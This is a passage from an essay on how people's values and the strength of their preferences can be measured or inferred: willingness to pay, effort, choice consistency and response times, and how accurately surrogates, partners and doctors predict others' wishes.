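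Values can differ between two methods that both use risk, not just between one that uses risk and one that uses time. *Risk-risk versus standard gamble procedures for measuring health state utilities* compared the standard gamble with a method in which both options are risky. If people followed the axioms of expected utility theory, both methods should have produced the same scale, but the standard gamble gave substantially higher values. One possible explanation in the paper is that people are biased towards the status quo. If a patient is reluctant to give up a certain outcome for an uncertain one, she will accept less risk than her view of the condition warrants, and the condition will seem milder than she considers it.

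In *Valuing health states*, Dolan, Gudex and colleagues conclude that neither the standard gamble nor the time trade-off measures utility perfectly, because both make assumptions that are too restrictive, and they suggest choosing between the two on empirical grounds. A score from either method can therefore show that one condition is much worse than another more reliably than it can show exactly how much worse.

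### Willingness to pay

A person's *willingness to pay* for something is the largest sum she would give up to get it. We can estimate it from her purchases or ask her, but asking may give her a reason to lie. For example, a tenant who is asked what a repair is worth to her will name a low figure if she expects the landlord to charge her whatever she says, and a high one if she expects him to pay for the most urgent repairs himself.

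Experimenters can remove both incentives by drawing the price at random after she names her maximum. She buys at that price if it is no higher than her figure, and otherwise she doesn't buy. Suppose the repair is worth 400 dollars to her. If she says 300 and the price is 350, she misses a repair she would have been glad to buy. If she says 500 and the price is 450, she pays 50 dollars more than the repair is worth to her. Her figure affects whether she buys but not what she pays, so she does best by telling the truth. This assumes that she understands the procedure and had a figure in mind before anyone asked, which isn't always true.

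Her answer also depends on her alternatives. If she could hire her own plumber for 150 dollars, she would not pay the landlord more than that, even if she would pay 2,000 dollars rather than live with the leak. The 150 dollars measure what the landlord's offer is worth to her when she can also hire a plumber. To learn how much the leak itself matters to her, we would have to know what she would pay if nobody else could repair it.

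The main problem with willingness to pay is that a poor tenant may offer less for a repair than a richer tenant who needs it less. For small sums, what a person will pay is roughly the value of the thing to her divided by the value of a dollar to her. Suppose we could measure how much things matter to two tenants on a common scale. The repair is worth 12 points to the poorer tenant and 3 points to the richer one, but a dollar is worth 0.06 points to her and 0.005 to him, so she will offer 200 dollars and he will offer 600.

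This is much less of a problem when we compare things that matter to the same person. If the poorer tenant would pay 200 dollars for the repair and 50 dollars for new blinds, the repair matters about four times as much to her, because a dollar is worth about the same to her in both cases.

Gerasimou proposes a way to compare people without comparing their dollar valuations. In his example, one football fan values tickets to three matches at 2,000, 1,500 and 800 dollars, and another values the same tickets at 100, 40 and 20 dollars. Getting the best ticket instead of the second-best is worth 500 dollars to the first fan and 60 to the second. But getting the second-best ticket instead of the worst is worth 700 dollars to the first fan, which is more than the 500, and 20 to the second, which is less than the 60. On Gerasimou's criterion, the second fan should therefore get the best ticket.

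The criterion needs only each person's ranking of their own improvements. We could learn this without mentioning money by asking, for example, whether someone prefers *a* to *b* more than *c* to *d*. But to compare the two fans, we have to assume that an improvement matters more to the person who ranks it higher among their own. The first fan may be richer, or he may love football and care a great deal about all three matches, and we can't tell which from the rankings.

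### Effort as a price

People also give up time and effort for things they care about, and others can see them doing it. Suppose the tenant gives up 90 dollars in wages to stay home for an afternoon and let the plumber in. The landlord can infer that the repair is worth at least 90 dollars to her. If she would refuse to miss a full day, which would cost her 180 dollars, he can also infer that it is worth at most 180 dollars to her.

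Jara-Ettinger, Gweon and colleagues (2016), in *The Naïve Utility Calculus*, propose that from early childhood, people assume that others estimate the reward of each possible plan, subtract its cost, and choose the plan with the highest result, or do nothing if every result is negative. This assumption lets observers work backwards from what someone does to the rewards and costs that would best explain it. Jara-Ettinger and colleagues do not claim that anyone actually makes decisions this precisely.

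In one experiment, five-year-olds watched a puppet choose crackers over cookies when both were equally far away, and cookies over crackers when the cookies were closer. The children realized that the puppet preferred crackers, which they couldn't have learned by counting its choices, since it chose each snack once. In another experiment, children learned that one puppet liked crackers more than cookies and that another liked both the same. Both puppets took cookies from a low box instead of crackers from a high one. When asked which puppet couldn't climb, the children picked the one that preferred crackers, because it had a reason to climb and hadn't done so.

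The second experiment shows that an observer has to know either the cost or the reward to work out the other. Costs differ between people. Missing a day's work may cost one tenant 180 dollars and another nothing, if he gets paid leave. Jara-Ettinger and colleagues found that even two-year-olds take such differences into account. When two puppets refused to help a parent work a toy, the children thought the one who found the toy difficult was nicer than the one who found it easy.

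People also act on what they expect to give up and gain, and those expectations may be wrong. In another study, four-year-olds saw two puppets choose a rambutan over an African cucumber, and then one of the puppets said "yuck". The children inferred that this was the puppet that had never seen the fruits before. Similarly, if the tenant stayed home because the plumber had promised to finish in ten minutes, the afternoon she lost is weak evidence of what she would have given up knowingly.

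An observer may also not know whether an action is a burden. A man who climbs a mountain to reach a café may love the café's cake, or he may love climbing. Jara-Ettinger and colleagues suggest that people assume by default that actions are burdensome and outcomes rewarding, and look for another explanation when this one doesn't fit. People also act partly to satisfy others. If the tenant stays home partly to please the landlord, the landlord will overestimate how much she wants the repair.

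### What infants infer from effort

*Ten-month-old infants infer the value of goals from the costs of actions* (Liu, Ullman and colleagues, 2017) tested whether babies who can't yet walk or talk use the effort someone makes to reach a goal to infer how much they value it. The researchers showed 80 infants short animations in which one character, the agent, could go to either of two others, the targets. In the first experiment, barriers of different heights fell in the agent's way. To reach one target, the agent jumped over a low barrier but refused to jump over a medium one. To reach the other, it jumped over a medium barrier but refused a high one. The agent jumped and refused equally often for both targets, and made the same sounds.

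The infants then saw the agent between the two targets on level ground, with nothing in the way. Sometimes it went to the target it had made more effort to reach, and sometimes to the other. Infants tend to look longer at events they don't expect, so the researchers measured how long they looked.

In the second experiment, the agent climbed ramps of different steepness, to rule out that infants were responding only to how far or how fast it moved. In the third, it jumped over gaps of different widths, so that it never had to go higher for the preferred target. The average looking times were as follows.

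| What was in the agent's way | Infants | Agent chose the target it had made less effort for | Agent chose the target it had made more effort for |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Barriers | 24 | 28.4 seconds | 21.8 seconds |
| Ramps | 24 | 30.9 seconds | 27.1 seconds |
| Gaps | 32 | 23.1 seconds | 17.5 seconds |

In every experiment, the infants looked longer when the agent chose the target it had made less effort to reach. The average difference was about 5 seconds. Looking times varied widely among infants, with a standard deviation of about 14 seconds, so the finding describes infants as a group.

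Liu and colleagues conclude that infants form *ordinal* representations of reward, and the animations didn't require more than that. The agent's choices put the value of one target between the low and medium levels of effort and the value of the other between the medium and high levels, so infants could rank the second higher without knowing how far apart the values were. To test whether infants also grasp how much more the agent wants one target, researchers would have to vary the size of the difference and see whether the infants' expectations change with it.

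### Inconsistency as evidence

So far we have treated inconsistent choices as a nuisance, but they can be informative. Someone who always chooses A over B may prefer it slightly or greatly. If she chooses A seven times out of ten, the two are probably close. The *logit rule* gives this idea a precise form:

$$P(A \text{ over } B) = \frac{1}{1 + \exp\!\big(-b\,(u_A - u_B)\big)}$$

Here *u* is the value of each option to her, and *b* is how reliably her choices follow those values. If *b* is 0, she chooses at random, and if it is very large, she almost always chooses the option she values more. The logarithm of the odds that she chooses A equals *b* times the difference in value. When this product is 0, 1, 2 or 3, she chooses A 50, 73, 88 or 95 percent of the time.

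Suppose a tenant chooses a morning appointment over an afternoon one 73 percent of the time, and an afternoon appointment over an evening one 88 percent of the time. The log odds of these choices are about 1 and 2. If the log odds are proportional to the difference in how much she values the two options, the second difference is twice the first. This rule also lets us predict, as her ranking alone would not, that she will choose morning over evening about 95 percent of the time, because those log odds should be 1 + 2 = 3. If she does so only 75 percent of the time, the rule doesn't describe her.

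*Multinomial logit processes and preference discovery* (Cerreia-Vioglio, Maccheroni and colleagues, 2021) shows why choices must be somewhat inconsistent to reveal how much someone prefers one option to another. In its example, someone chooses between QR codes that each pay one euro per black square. With no time to look, he chooses whichever code catches his eye, and his choices reveal nothing about what he wants. With unlimited time, he counts the squares and always takes the best code. His choices then reveal his ranking, but they would be the same whether the best code had one more black square than the next or a hundred more. With only a few seconds, he makes more mistakes when the codes have similar numbers of black squares, so the frequency of his mistakes is evidence of how much he prefers the better code.

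The rule is therefore least informative about the largest differences. If the tenant chooses A over B 20 times out of 20, we can be fairly sure that she would choose it at least 86 percent of the time, because at any lower rate the chance of her never choosing B would be less than about 1 in 20. But we can't tell whether the rate is 90 percent or 99.99 percent, although the second implies a difference in value about four times as large. And when the difference is as large as that between dinner and anaphylaxis, we know which the guest prefers without offering her the choice 20 times. We can measure large differences by adding something to the worse option until the person starts to waver. If the tenant takes the earlier repair over 300 dollars 88 percent of the time and over 500 dollars only 12 percent of the time, the repair is worth about 400 dollars to her.

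The choices alone can't separate *b* from the values. A product of 1 could come from a careless person and a large difference in value, or from a careful person and a small difference. This may not matter within one person, as long as she is equally careful each time, because *b* then cancels out of the ratios. It does matter when we compare two people, or the same person on a quiet day and a busy one.

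The rule also assumes that her inconsistency comes from error, but she may have good reasons to choose differently, such as having less money at the end of the month or wanting a change from yesterday's lunch. The rule assumes too that the odds between two options don't depend on what else is available. Suppose she is equally likely to choose a plumber or 400 dollars. If we add a second plumber who is just as good, the rule predicts that she will choose each option a third of the time. She will more likely still take the money half the time and split the other half between the plumbers. An observer who saw her choose the first plumber a quarter of the time and the money half the time would wrongly conclude that the repair had become less valuable to her.

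### How long people take to choose

A quick decision often indicates a strong preference. Psychologists use the *drift diffusion model* to explain choices between two options. In this model, noisy evidence for each option accumulates over time, and the person decides when the evidence for one is far enough ahead. This happens quickly if she much prefers one option. If the options are almost equally good, she takes longer and is more likely to choose the worse one.

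Konovalov and Krajbich (2019), in *Revealed strength of preference*, tested whether response times can distinguish people who make the same choice. They asked 61 people to accept or refuse a gamble with equal chances of winning $12 and losing $7.50. Someone for whom losses count 1.6 times as much as gains should be indifferent. Losses probably count more than this for the 44 people who refused, but their answers don't show how much more. Those who refused slowly should be closer to 1.6 than those who refused at once. Among these 44, the correlation between speed of refusal and dislike of losses, as estimated from all 30 of each person's choices, was 0.43. This is impressive for a single question, but ranking people by speed would still put many pairs in the wrong order. Among the 17 who accepted, the correlation was 0.41, which could more easily be due to chance in such a small group.

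Response times can be useful even when we don't know what someone chose. A slow answer shows that the person is nearly indifferent, but not which option she leans toward. Konovalov and Krajbich suggest asking a second question. Suppose Anne and Bob each take five seconds to choose between 25 dollars today and 40 dollars in two weeks. We then raise the later sum to 50 dollars, and Anne takes six seconds while Bob takes four. The change made Bob's decision easier, so he was probably already inclined to wait, and it made Anne's harder, so she was probably inclined to take the money now.

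Konovalov and Krajbich used only the slowest tenth of each person's choices to estimate how that person felt about losses, delays and unequal payments. These estimates correlated at 0.44 to 0.71 with estimates based on what the same people chose. *Measuring intertemporal preferences using response times* also found that response times and choices gave nearly identical estimates of how much people discount money they will receive later.

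Slow decisions also tend to be less stable. Konovalov and Krajbich looked at people who had faced the same gambles twice. The choices that people later reversed had taken a median of 2.36 seconds, compared with 1.4 seconds for those they repeated. This is what we would expect if hesitation and inconsistency are both signs that the options are close in value to the person choosing.

Ordinary people also use the speed of a choice to judge how strongly someone prefers what they chose. Gates, Callaway and colleagues (2021), in *A rational model of people's inferences about others' preferences*, showed 415 people videos of someone choosing between two bowls after 3, 5, 7 or 9 seconds. Viewers rated the strength of the person's preference for the chosen item from 0 to 50. Their ratings fell by about 2.9 points for each extra second, from roughly 36 after three seconds to 19 after nine. About a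 tenth of viewers always gave the maximum rating, whatever the time.

In a second experiment, 478 people saw someone choose A over B in three seconds and A over C in nine. The choices alone did not show whether the person preferred B or C, but the slower choice suggested that C had come closer to being chosen over A. On average, viewers gave the person a 58 percent chance of choosing C over B. When the choices alone settled the question, they gave the expected choice a 72 to 75 percent chance. Viewers therefore used response times, but cautiously. The researchers had set the times in the videos, so these experiments show how people interpret hesitation but not how often their interpretations are correct.

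A fast choice may also be a careless one. In the drift diffusion model, carefulness is the lead θ that one option needs before the person decides. If μ is the average speed at which evidence for A builds up, which depends on how much more she values it, and σ is the amount of noise, then

$$P(A) = \frac{1}{1 + \exp(-2\mu\theta/\sigma^2)} \qquad \text{average time} = \frac{\theta}{\mu}\tanh\!\left(\frac{\mu\theta}{\sigma^2}\right)$$

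The first equation is the logit rule again, with carefulness as part of *b*. If a tenant who chooses A 73 percent of the time becomes twice as careful, she will choose it 88 percent of the time and take about 3.3 times as long on average. Her preference has not changed, but an observer who saw only her choices would think it had become stronger, and one who saw only her response times would think it had become weaker. An observer who saw both could tell that she was being more careful. Gates and colleagues found that people make some allowance for carefulness when they know whether a decision-maker is feeling cautious or careless.

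Many other things affect response times. *ResponseRank* (Kaufmann, Metz and colleagues, 2025) uses them to help train AI systems on human preferences, but describes such signals as often noisy and confounded. A guest who hesitates over a menu may be checking it for walnuts. Konovalov and Krajbich note that response times also depend on a decision's complexity and stakes, and that a shopper who knows a seller is timing her can hide how keen she is. They mostly studied decisions that took one to three seconds, so their results may not apply to a patient who spends a month deciding whether to have an operation. Even if they do, her hesitation would suggest only that having the operation seems about as good to her as not having it, and her health could still matter to her more than anything else.

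## How well do people judge how much something matters to others?

People mostly guess how much something matters to someone else, using what they know about the person and about people in general. They rarely time how long the person hesitates or offer them gambles. De Font-Reaulx's case that an AI could work out people's values relies on such guesses being good. Researchers have tested them by asking one person to predict another's answers and comparing the two. People are often right about what others want and don't want, but they are much less reliable about how strongly. In many studies, though, a wrong guess could come from misjudging either what someone wants or how strongly they want it.

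### Relatives predicting medical choices

Much of the evidence comes from medicine. When a patient is too ill to decide about her treatment, doctors usually ask a *surrogate*, often her spouse or another close relative, what she would have chosen. Shalowitz, Garrett-Mayer and Wendler (2006), in *The accuracy of surrogate decision makers*, reviewed 16 studies of how often surrogates get this right. *How Should Treatment Decisions Be Made for Incapacitated Patients, and Why?* explains how the studies worked. Researchers described a situation, such as a coma after a major stroke, and asked patients whether they would want treatments such as a ventilator or CPR. They then asked each patient's surrogate, separately, to predict the patient's answers. The studies covered 2,595 pairs of patients and surrogates, who gave 19,526 pairs of answers.

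The surrogates were right 68 percent of the time, according to *Prediction of life-story narrative for end-of-life surrogate's decision-making is inadequate*, which summarizes the review. A coin toss would have been right about half the time. Surrogates chosen by the patients did no better than next of kin assigned by law.

A later review, *Advance Care Planning in the Context of Dementia* (Clayton, Supiano and colleagues, 2024), found a similar figure, a median accuracy of 71 percent, across studies in which at least one scenario involved dementia or a similar condition. The middle half of the results fell between 64 and 75 percent, but the full range was 33 to 100 percent.

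These studies use yes-or-no questions, but a patient's answer depends on how much things matter to her as well as on what she wants, because a treatment such as a ventilator has both good and bad consequences for her. Her husband may know that she wants to live and that she dreads being kept alive by a machine, and still be wrong about which matters more to her. If he predicts the wrong answer, we can't tell whether he misunderstood what she wants or only how much she wants it.

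The 68 percent figure also leaves out how serious each mistake is, because every wrong answer counts the same. A husband's wrong guess about CPR matters little to a patient who had almost no preference, but if she felt strongly, it could be the worst mistake anyone makes about her care.

### When most people would choose the same thing

A surrogate can score well without knowing anything about the particular patient if most patients want the same thing. *The accuracy of surrogate decision makers: informed consent in hypothetical acute stroke scenarios* shows how much this can raise scores. The researchers asked 200 patients to imagine having a stroke and to choose between a clot-dissolving drug and an alternative. Their surrogates predicted 76.5 percent of the answers correctly. The table compares the surrogates' accuracy with the share of patients who gave the more common answer.

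| Choice | Surrogates who predicted correctly | Patients who gave the more common answer |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Drug or no treatment | 96% | 97.5% |
| Drug or a procedure to remove the clot | 87% | 90.5% |
| Drug or a standard randomized trial | 74% | 78.5% |
| Drug or an adaptive randomized trial | 49% | 58% |

In every row, someone who had never met the patients could have been right more often than the surrogates by always giving the more common answer. This comparison is slightly unfair, because we learned which answer was more common only by asking the patients. But it shows that the surrogates' knowledge of the individual patient added very little.

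Researchers often correct for this with a statistic called *kappa*:

$$\kappa = \frac{p_o - p_e}{1 - p_e}$$

Here *p*ₒ is how often the two people agree, and *p*ₑ is how often they would agree by chance, given how often each answers yes and no. Kappa is 1 if they always agree and 0 if they agree as often as they would by chance. In the first scenario, 97.5 percent of patients wanted the drug and surrogates predicted yes equally often, so they would have agreed about 95.1 percent of the time by chance. They actually agreed 96 percent of the time, so kappa was only 0.18. In the fourth scenario, it was −0.02.

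The surrogates did worst when patients had unusual wishes, which is when patients needed them most. Only five of the 200 patients preferred no treatment to the drug, and the surrogates identified one of them. Nineteen preferred the procedure to the drug, and the surrogates identified two.

*I Wish I Knew* (Meier, Wieczorek and colleagues, 2025) compared what 667 people in Switzerland aged 50 or over thought their partners wanted with what the partners said. Three of the questions were about treatment: whether the partner would want CPR in their current health, whether they would refuse life-prolonging measures if they were unlikely to regain the capacity to decide, and whether they would accept reduced awareness to escape unbearable symptoms. On average, people got 1.9 of the three right. Always predicting the more common answer, which 63.3, 94.6 and 59.1 percent of participants gave, would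 have got about 2.2 right. Participants could also answer "don't know", which helps to explain why they scored lower.

### Right about what matters, wrong about how much

Meier and colleagues also asked about eleven things that people might care about in the last six months of life, such as living without pain, not dying alone and being able to feed themselves. Each person rated these as very important, important, not so important or not important, and predicted their partner's ratings. On average, people correctly predicted whether their partner's rating would be one of the top two or one of the bottom two for 8.6 of the 11 items. They predicted the exact rating for an average of 5.1.

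Every exact match is also on the correct side, so the first score had to be at least as high as the second. The gap alone therefore doesn't show that people are worse at judging magnitude. The 8.6 predictions on the correct side are more informative. Of these, 5.1, or 59 percent, were exactly right. Someone who knew only the correct side and tossed a coin between its two ratings would have been exactly right 50 percent of the time, so knowing their partner, often for decades, barely improved people's guesses about strength.

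Even the first score partly reflects wishes that most participants shared. More than 90 percent thought it important or very important to be able to communicate and to feed themselves, so it was easy to predict that a partner would think so too.

A 2009 study led by Whitlatch most clearly separates knowing that something matters to someone from knowing how much. As Clayton and colleagues summarize it, 267 people with cognitive impairment rated how much 24 values mattered to them, and the relatives or others who might decide for them predicted the ratings. The second group was generally right about which values were important but significantly underestimated how important 16 of the 24 were.

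Neither study measures how much something matters by what people would give up for it. A husband might know exactly how much discomfort his wife would put up with to stay mentally alert, but call this "important" when she calls it "very important". Some of the mismatches could therefore come from people using these words differently. Whitlatch's result is harder to explain this way, because such differences should make predictions too high about as often as too low, unless people describe their own values in stronger terms than other people's.

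Doctors can also be wrong about what comes first for their patients. Mulley, Trimble and Elwyn (2012), in *Stop the silent misdiagnosis*, report that doctors believed 71 percent of patients with breast cancer considered keeping their breast a top priority, but only 7 percent did. Doctors also believed 96 percent of patients considering chemotherapy gave top priority to living as long as possible, but 59 percent did. These figures come from *Development of instruments to measure the quality of breast cancer treatment decisions* (2010), whose main aim was to identify the facts and goals that matter in such decisions.

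The breast cancer figures concern whether keeping her breast was a patient's top priority. Almost every patient would presumably rather keep her breast if nothing else were at stake, so the doctors were right about what patients wanted. A patient could care a great deal about keeping her breast and still not rank it first, because she cared more about never needing another operation. The figures also describe doctors and patients as groups, so they don't show how often a doctor misjudges an individual patient.

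### What other people would pay

Studies of willingness to pay test magnitude more directly, because both the prediction and the answer are amounts. Frederick (2012) found in *Overestimating Others' Willingness to Pay* that people consistently guess too high. In one of his experiments, described in PLANADVISER's *How Much Would You Pay For That?*, 35 MIT students bid on ten products and estimated the median bid for each. Their estimates averaged 43 percent too high. According to *From teddy bears to iPhones, we overestimate what others will pay for* (2011), the bias averaged 40 percent across groups that included business students, people at summer picnics in Boston and an online sample broadly representative of the United States. People also overestimated what others would pay for imaginary goods, so recalling shop prices can't fully explain the bias.

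An error like this does more harm in some decisions than in others. A landlord who overestimates by 40 percent what his tenant would pay for each improvement can still be right that a repair matters four times as much to her as new blinds. But if she would pay at most 200 dollars for the repair, he will guess 280 and wrongly expect her to accept a surcharge of 250. Frederick's averages don't show whether people can correctly judge how much more one thing matters than another to a particular person.

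The bias disappeared when Frederick asked about payments other than money, such as how many pencils people would sharpen to get a product. He concludes that many people don't appreciate how others feel about spending money. A landlord who knew exactly how much the repair mattered to the tenant would still guess 280 dollars instead of 200 if he thought each dollar mattered about 30 percent less to her than it does.

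Frederick found no tendency to overestimate the prices at which others would sell. If people simply underestimated how much a dollar is worth to others, they should make that error too, since a seller who cares less about each dollar will ask for more of them. The mistake therefore seems specific to parting with money.

In *Overestimating the Valuations and Preferences of Others*, Jung, Moon and Nelson (2020) report 12 studies with 17,594 participants, which found a broader tendency to overestimate how much others value things. Young (2020) describes several of the studies in *We consistently overestimate how much other people will enjoy or pay for*. Participants thought that others would pay more for a cinema ticket than they themselves would, get more enjoyment from a flight to Paris or a month with a private driver, and wait longer to see a new Star Wars film. The bias also applied to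 unpleasant things. Participants thought that others would pay more than they themselves would to avoid eating three large jalapeño peppers with nothing to drink, and would find the experience worse.

We can tell this is a mistake without knowing what any particular person would pay. If everyone in a group says the typical member would pay more than they themselves would, they can't all be right. But the mistake is about the average, and some of them really would pay less than most.

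According to *Overestimating the Valuations of Others*, an earlier version of the paper, people estimate how much others value an experience from whether it is positive or negative. For example, they know that a holiday in the Bahamas is good, and assume it will be wholly good for someone else. When they think of going themselves, they also remember that they get bored on beaches and burn easily. If this is right, people guess too high because most things have at least some drawbacks for the person who gets them.

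Two results support this explanation. The bias vanished when Jung and colleagues asked about winning 500 dollars, which has no obvious drawbacks. It also shrank when they prompted participants to consider how much people's preferences differ.

This explanation doesn't easily account for Frederick's pencil result, though. If people imagine that others will enjoy a product more, they should also expect others to sharpen more pencils for it. Frederick's explanation, in turn, doesn't predict that people will overestimate how long others will wait or how much they will enjoy something. There may be two biases, and the studies don't show how much each contributes.

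People overestimated what strangers would pay for products, but in Whitlatch's study they underestimated how much values mattered to someone they knew well. We therefore can't correct every guess by reducing it. Until we know what causes each error, a host can't tell whether to raise or lower his own estimate.

### How well couples predict each other's tastes

In two experiments in Eyal, Steffel and Epley's *Perspective Mistaking*, people predicted, on a scale from 1 to 7, how much their partner liked or disliked 37 activities, such as playing tennis, visiting family and doing the dishes. Among those given no advice on how to predict, the average correlation between predictions and the partner's ratings was 0.64 in one experiment and 0.68 in the other. They were exactly right about 12 of the 37 activities.

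These correlations don't show whether people know how strongly their partners like or dislike things, because someone could get a higher correlation by knowing only which things their partner likes and which they dislike. Suppose a woman rates activities using 1, 2, 3, 5, 6 and 7 equally often. Her husband knows which activities she likes and which she dislikes, but has no idea how strongly, so he predicts 6 for everything she likes and 2 for everything she dislikes. His predictions will have a correlation of about 0.93 with her ratings, and a third of them will be exactly right. Real partners scored lower than this, so they must sometimes have been wrong, or at least unsure, about whether their partner liked or disliked something.

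A correlation can also fail to show consistent exaggeration. If the husband moved every prediction further from the middle of the scale by the same factor, his correlation would not change, even though he would now overestimate how strongly she likes and dislikes things.

### Why people misjudge each other

The most familiar explanation is projection, or assuming that others want what we would want. Meier and colleagues note that surrogates often project their own preferences onto patients. *A mixed methods investigation of end-of-life surrogate decisions among older adults* found that surrogates believed they should follow their partner's wishes but could not fully set aside their own.

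Projection can sometimes make predictions more accurate. Eyal and colleagues cite a 1987 study by Hoch in which married couples would have predicted each other's preferences more accurately if they had given their own answers. Spouses tend to agree, so a husband's own opinion is good evidence about his wife's, and he can do worse by trying to correct for differences he doesn't understand. A landlord has less in common with his tenant. If he earns five times as much as she does, what he would pay for a quick repair is a poor guide to what she would pay.

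People may project their circumstances onto others as well as their tastes. *An Experiment on Interpersonal Projection Bias*, which examines how people predict others' willingness to work, points out that a manager assigning projects must consider how tired each worker is. A well-rested manager might know that his staff dislike overtime and still underestimate how much they would dislike it tonight.

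Attitudes to risk can cause errors too. *A mixed methods investigation* suggests that a surrogate who gives the wrong answer may understand the patient's wishes but be more or less willing to take risks than she is. A husband could know how bad his wife would find life with severe brain damage and how much she would value a full recovery, yet still accept risky surgery that she would refuse.

An observer can rely on what most people want instead of projecting. This would have worked better than the surrogates' own judgment in the stroke study, but it can't identify people whose wishes are unusual. Mulley and colleagues suggest that doctors start from data on what similar patients have said or chosen, then talk to the patient, because no doctor should assume that a patient is average. An average is an even worse guide to how strongly someone wants something. If half of all tenants would pay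 50 dollars for a repair and half would pay 750, the average is 400, which is off by 350 dollars for every tenant.

People may also overlook what someone would have to give up. In *Opportunity Cost Neglect*, Frederick, Novemsky and colleagues found that shoppers often don't consider what else they could do with their money, and that they buy less when reminded of the alternatives. We are presumably even more likely to overlook other people's alternatives than our own. The landlord can imagine the tenant's leaking pipe, but not the overdue phone bill that she would pay first. This would help explain why people overestimate what others will pay, although the experiments tested people's own choices, not their predictions of anyone else's.

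### Do closeness, discussion and feedback help?

People predict their partner's answers better than a stranger's, but they are also much more confident about them. In one of Eyal and colleagues' experiments, participants predicted how much either their romantic partner or a stranger they had just met would agree with 21 statements, such as "I would like to spend a year in London or Paris", on a seven-point scale. Without special instructions, the correlation between predictions and real answers was 0.33 for partners and 0.07 for strangers. On average, people got 4.6 of the partners' answers exactly right and 3.4 of the strangers', while random guessing would have got 3. But they thought they had got 13.4 right for partners and 8.3 for strangers.

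Many people would advise someone in this position to imagine being the other person. Eyal and colleagues described their tests to 336 people, and 68 percent expected this advice to improve accuracy. The researchers then ran 25 experiments and found no consistent evidence that the advice helped and, if anything, it made predictions slightly worse.

Asking worked much better. In the last experiment, one member of each of 104 couples predicted their partner's answers to 20 statements. Before predicting, some spent five minutes writing about a day in their partner's life as if living it, some spent five minutes asking their partner about all or half of the statements, and the rest received no particular advice.

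| Preparation | Correlation with partner's answers | Exactly right, out of 20 | Believed they got right |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| No particular advice | 0.50 | 4.9 | 12.6 |
| Imagined the partner's day | 0.39 | 4.0 | 13.5 |
| Asked about the even-numbered half | 0.65 | 7.4 | 14.5 |
| Asked about the odd-numbered half | 0.66 | 6.4 | 13.5 |
| Asked about every statement | 0.81 | 8.6 | 14.8 |

Even people who had just discussed every statement with their partner guessed the partner's exact rating less than half the time. They had heard their partner's views in ordinary words and had to turn those words into a number. Their guesses were off by an average of 0.88 points on the seven-point scale, compared with 1.46 points for people who had no particular advice. They probably learned which side their partner was on more often than how strongly the partner felt, but the published averages don't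 separate the two.

Those who asked about half the statements improved only on that half. The researchers had deliberately chosen unrelated statements, so an answer to one gave no clue to the rest. The experiment therefore doesn't test how well people can work out someone's unknown values from known ones when those values depend on one another, like Miriam's wish to avoid the flu and her attitude to a vaccine.

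Medical studies have had mixed results on whether discussing treatment helps surrogates predict what patients want. The *life-story narrative* paper reports that in Shalowitz and colleagues' review, earlier conversations about treatment did not significantly improve accuracy. Several of the studies that Clayton and colleagues summarize had similar results. In one with 2,750 couples, surrogates were less often uncertain if the patient had discussed her preferences with someone, but they made just as many errors. In another with 300 pairs, though, the odds of a correct prediction were 1.89 times as high when the patient had talked in detail with the surrogate about end-of-life care. These studies mostly compare people who chose to have such conversations with those who didn't, and the two groups may differ in other ways. The conversations also varied. If a wife says that she never wants to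 be a burden, her husband learns something about the direction of her preferences, but very little about whether she would want a feeding tube for a month.

Some errors come from not knowing what a condition is like. In a study of 14 patient-surrogate pairs, also in Clayton and colleagues' review, every surrogate who watched a video of a patient with advanced dementia correctly predicted what their own patient would want, compared with a third of those who heard a verbal description. With so few people, the true effect could be much smaller. But it makes sense that information about the condition would help, since a surrogate may be picturing mild forgetfulness while the patient has seen advanced dementia.

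Feedback might also help, but people rarely get it. Mulley and colleagues describe two invented patients who both have unnecessary breast surgery. One turns out not to have had cancer, and the hospital opens an inquiry. The other does have cancer, but she later realizes that, being 78 with heart failure, she would have preferred hormone treatment. She says nothing, so her doctor never learns that he misjudged what she wanted. A relative who makes a decision for someone who never recovers also can't find out whether it was what that person wanted.

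Without feedback, people can't easily tell how good their guesses are. In the Swiss study, over 80 percent thought they knew their partner's wishes rather well or very well. These people were more accurate than the others, but in Eyal and colleagues' final experiment, confidence barely correlated with accuracy. A surrogate who feels sure may deserve somewhat more trust than one who doesn't, but not nearly as much as their confidence suggests.

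### Do people routinely predict each other's values?

De Font-Reaulx is right about the kind of case he uses. Nearly everyone would rather not have a scorpion in the bedroom, so nearly everyone can predict that Macron's cousin feels the same. Researchers ask about clinical trials, jokes and how the police should behave because people disagree about these. Their studies therefore probably underestimate how often people correctly judge whether someone wants something or wants to avoid it in everyday life, when most of what they need to know is that others want to be safe, comfortable and left in peace.

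We can't make the same excuse for their mistakes about how much something matters. Almost everyone wants to avoid pain, but in the Swiss study only 64.5 percent said living without pain was very important to them. An observer who relies on what people have in common can't tell who is in that group.

Frederick's average error of 40 percent is small compared with the factor of 3 we allowed for each of the host's guesses, and it would rarely change a decision about a serious danger. But it is an average over many people, and individual guesses can be much further off. If tenants would pay an average of 200 dollars, a landlord who guesses 280 for every tenant is 40 percent too high on average, even if one tenant would pay 20 dollars and another 1,000.

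The best evidence that people know more about direction than magnitude comes from verbal ratings in the studies of Swiss couples and Whitlatch's caregivers. The much larger body of research on treatment choices can't separate the two, and neither can the correlations for couples. Researchers could separate them by asking both people for amounts. For example, they could use the time trade-off to ask a patient how many months of life she would give up to avoid being on a ventilator, and then ask her husband to guess her answer.

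## Is there always a fact about how much something matters?

When researchers ask a husband to guess how much his wife would give up for something, they treat her answer as the correct one. But she may never have thought about it, and she might have named a different number if the interviewer had asked differently. In that case, there may have been no definite number for her husband to guess. Psychologists call a preference *constructed* if the person works it out only when someone asks, so the answer depends partly on how the question is asked.

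### When choices and prices disagree

Lichtenstein and Slovic (1971), in *Reversals of Preference Between Bids and Choices in Gambling Decisions*, showed that people will choose one bet over another and then put a higher price on the bet they turned down. They paired bets that were worth about the same on average. In one pair, the safer bet gave a 99% chance of winning $4 and a 1% chance of losing $1, while the riskier bet gave a 33% chance of winning $16 and a 67% chance of losing $2. The researchers asked 173 students to choose a bet from each pair. About an hour later, they asked the students to imagine owning each bet and name the lowest price they would sell it for.

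Of the 173 students, 127 put a higher price on the riskier bet every time they had chosen the safer one. The opposite reversal was rare, and 83 percent of the students never made it. The students also reported clear preferences. On a scale from 1 (slight) to 4 (very strong), those who chose a safer bet rated their preference for it at 3.10 on average when their prices later contradicted the choice, and at 3.06 when their prices agreed with it. The strength of preference they reported therefore did not predict whether they would reverse it.

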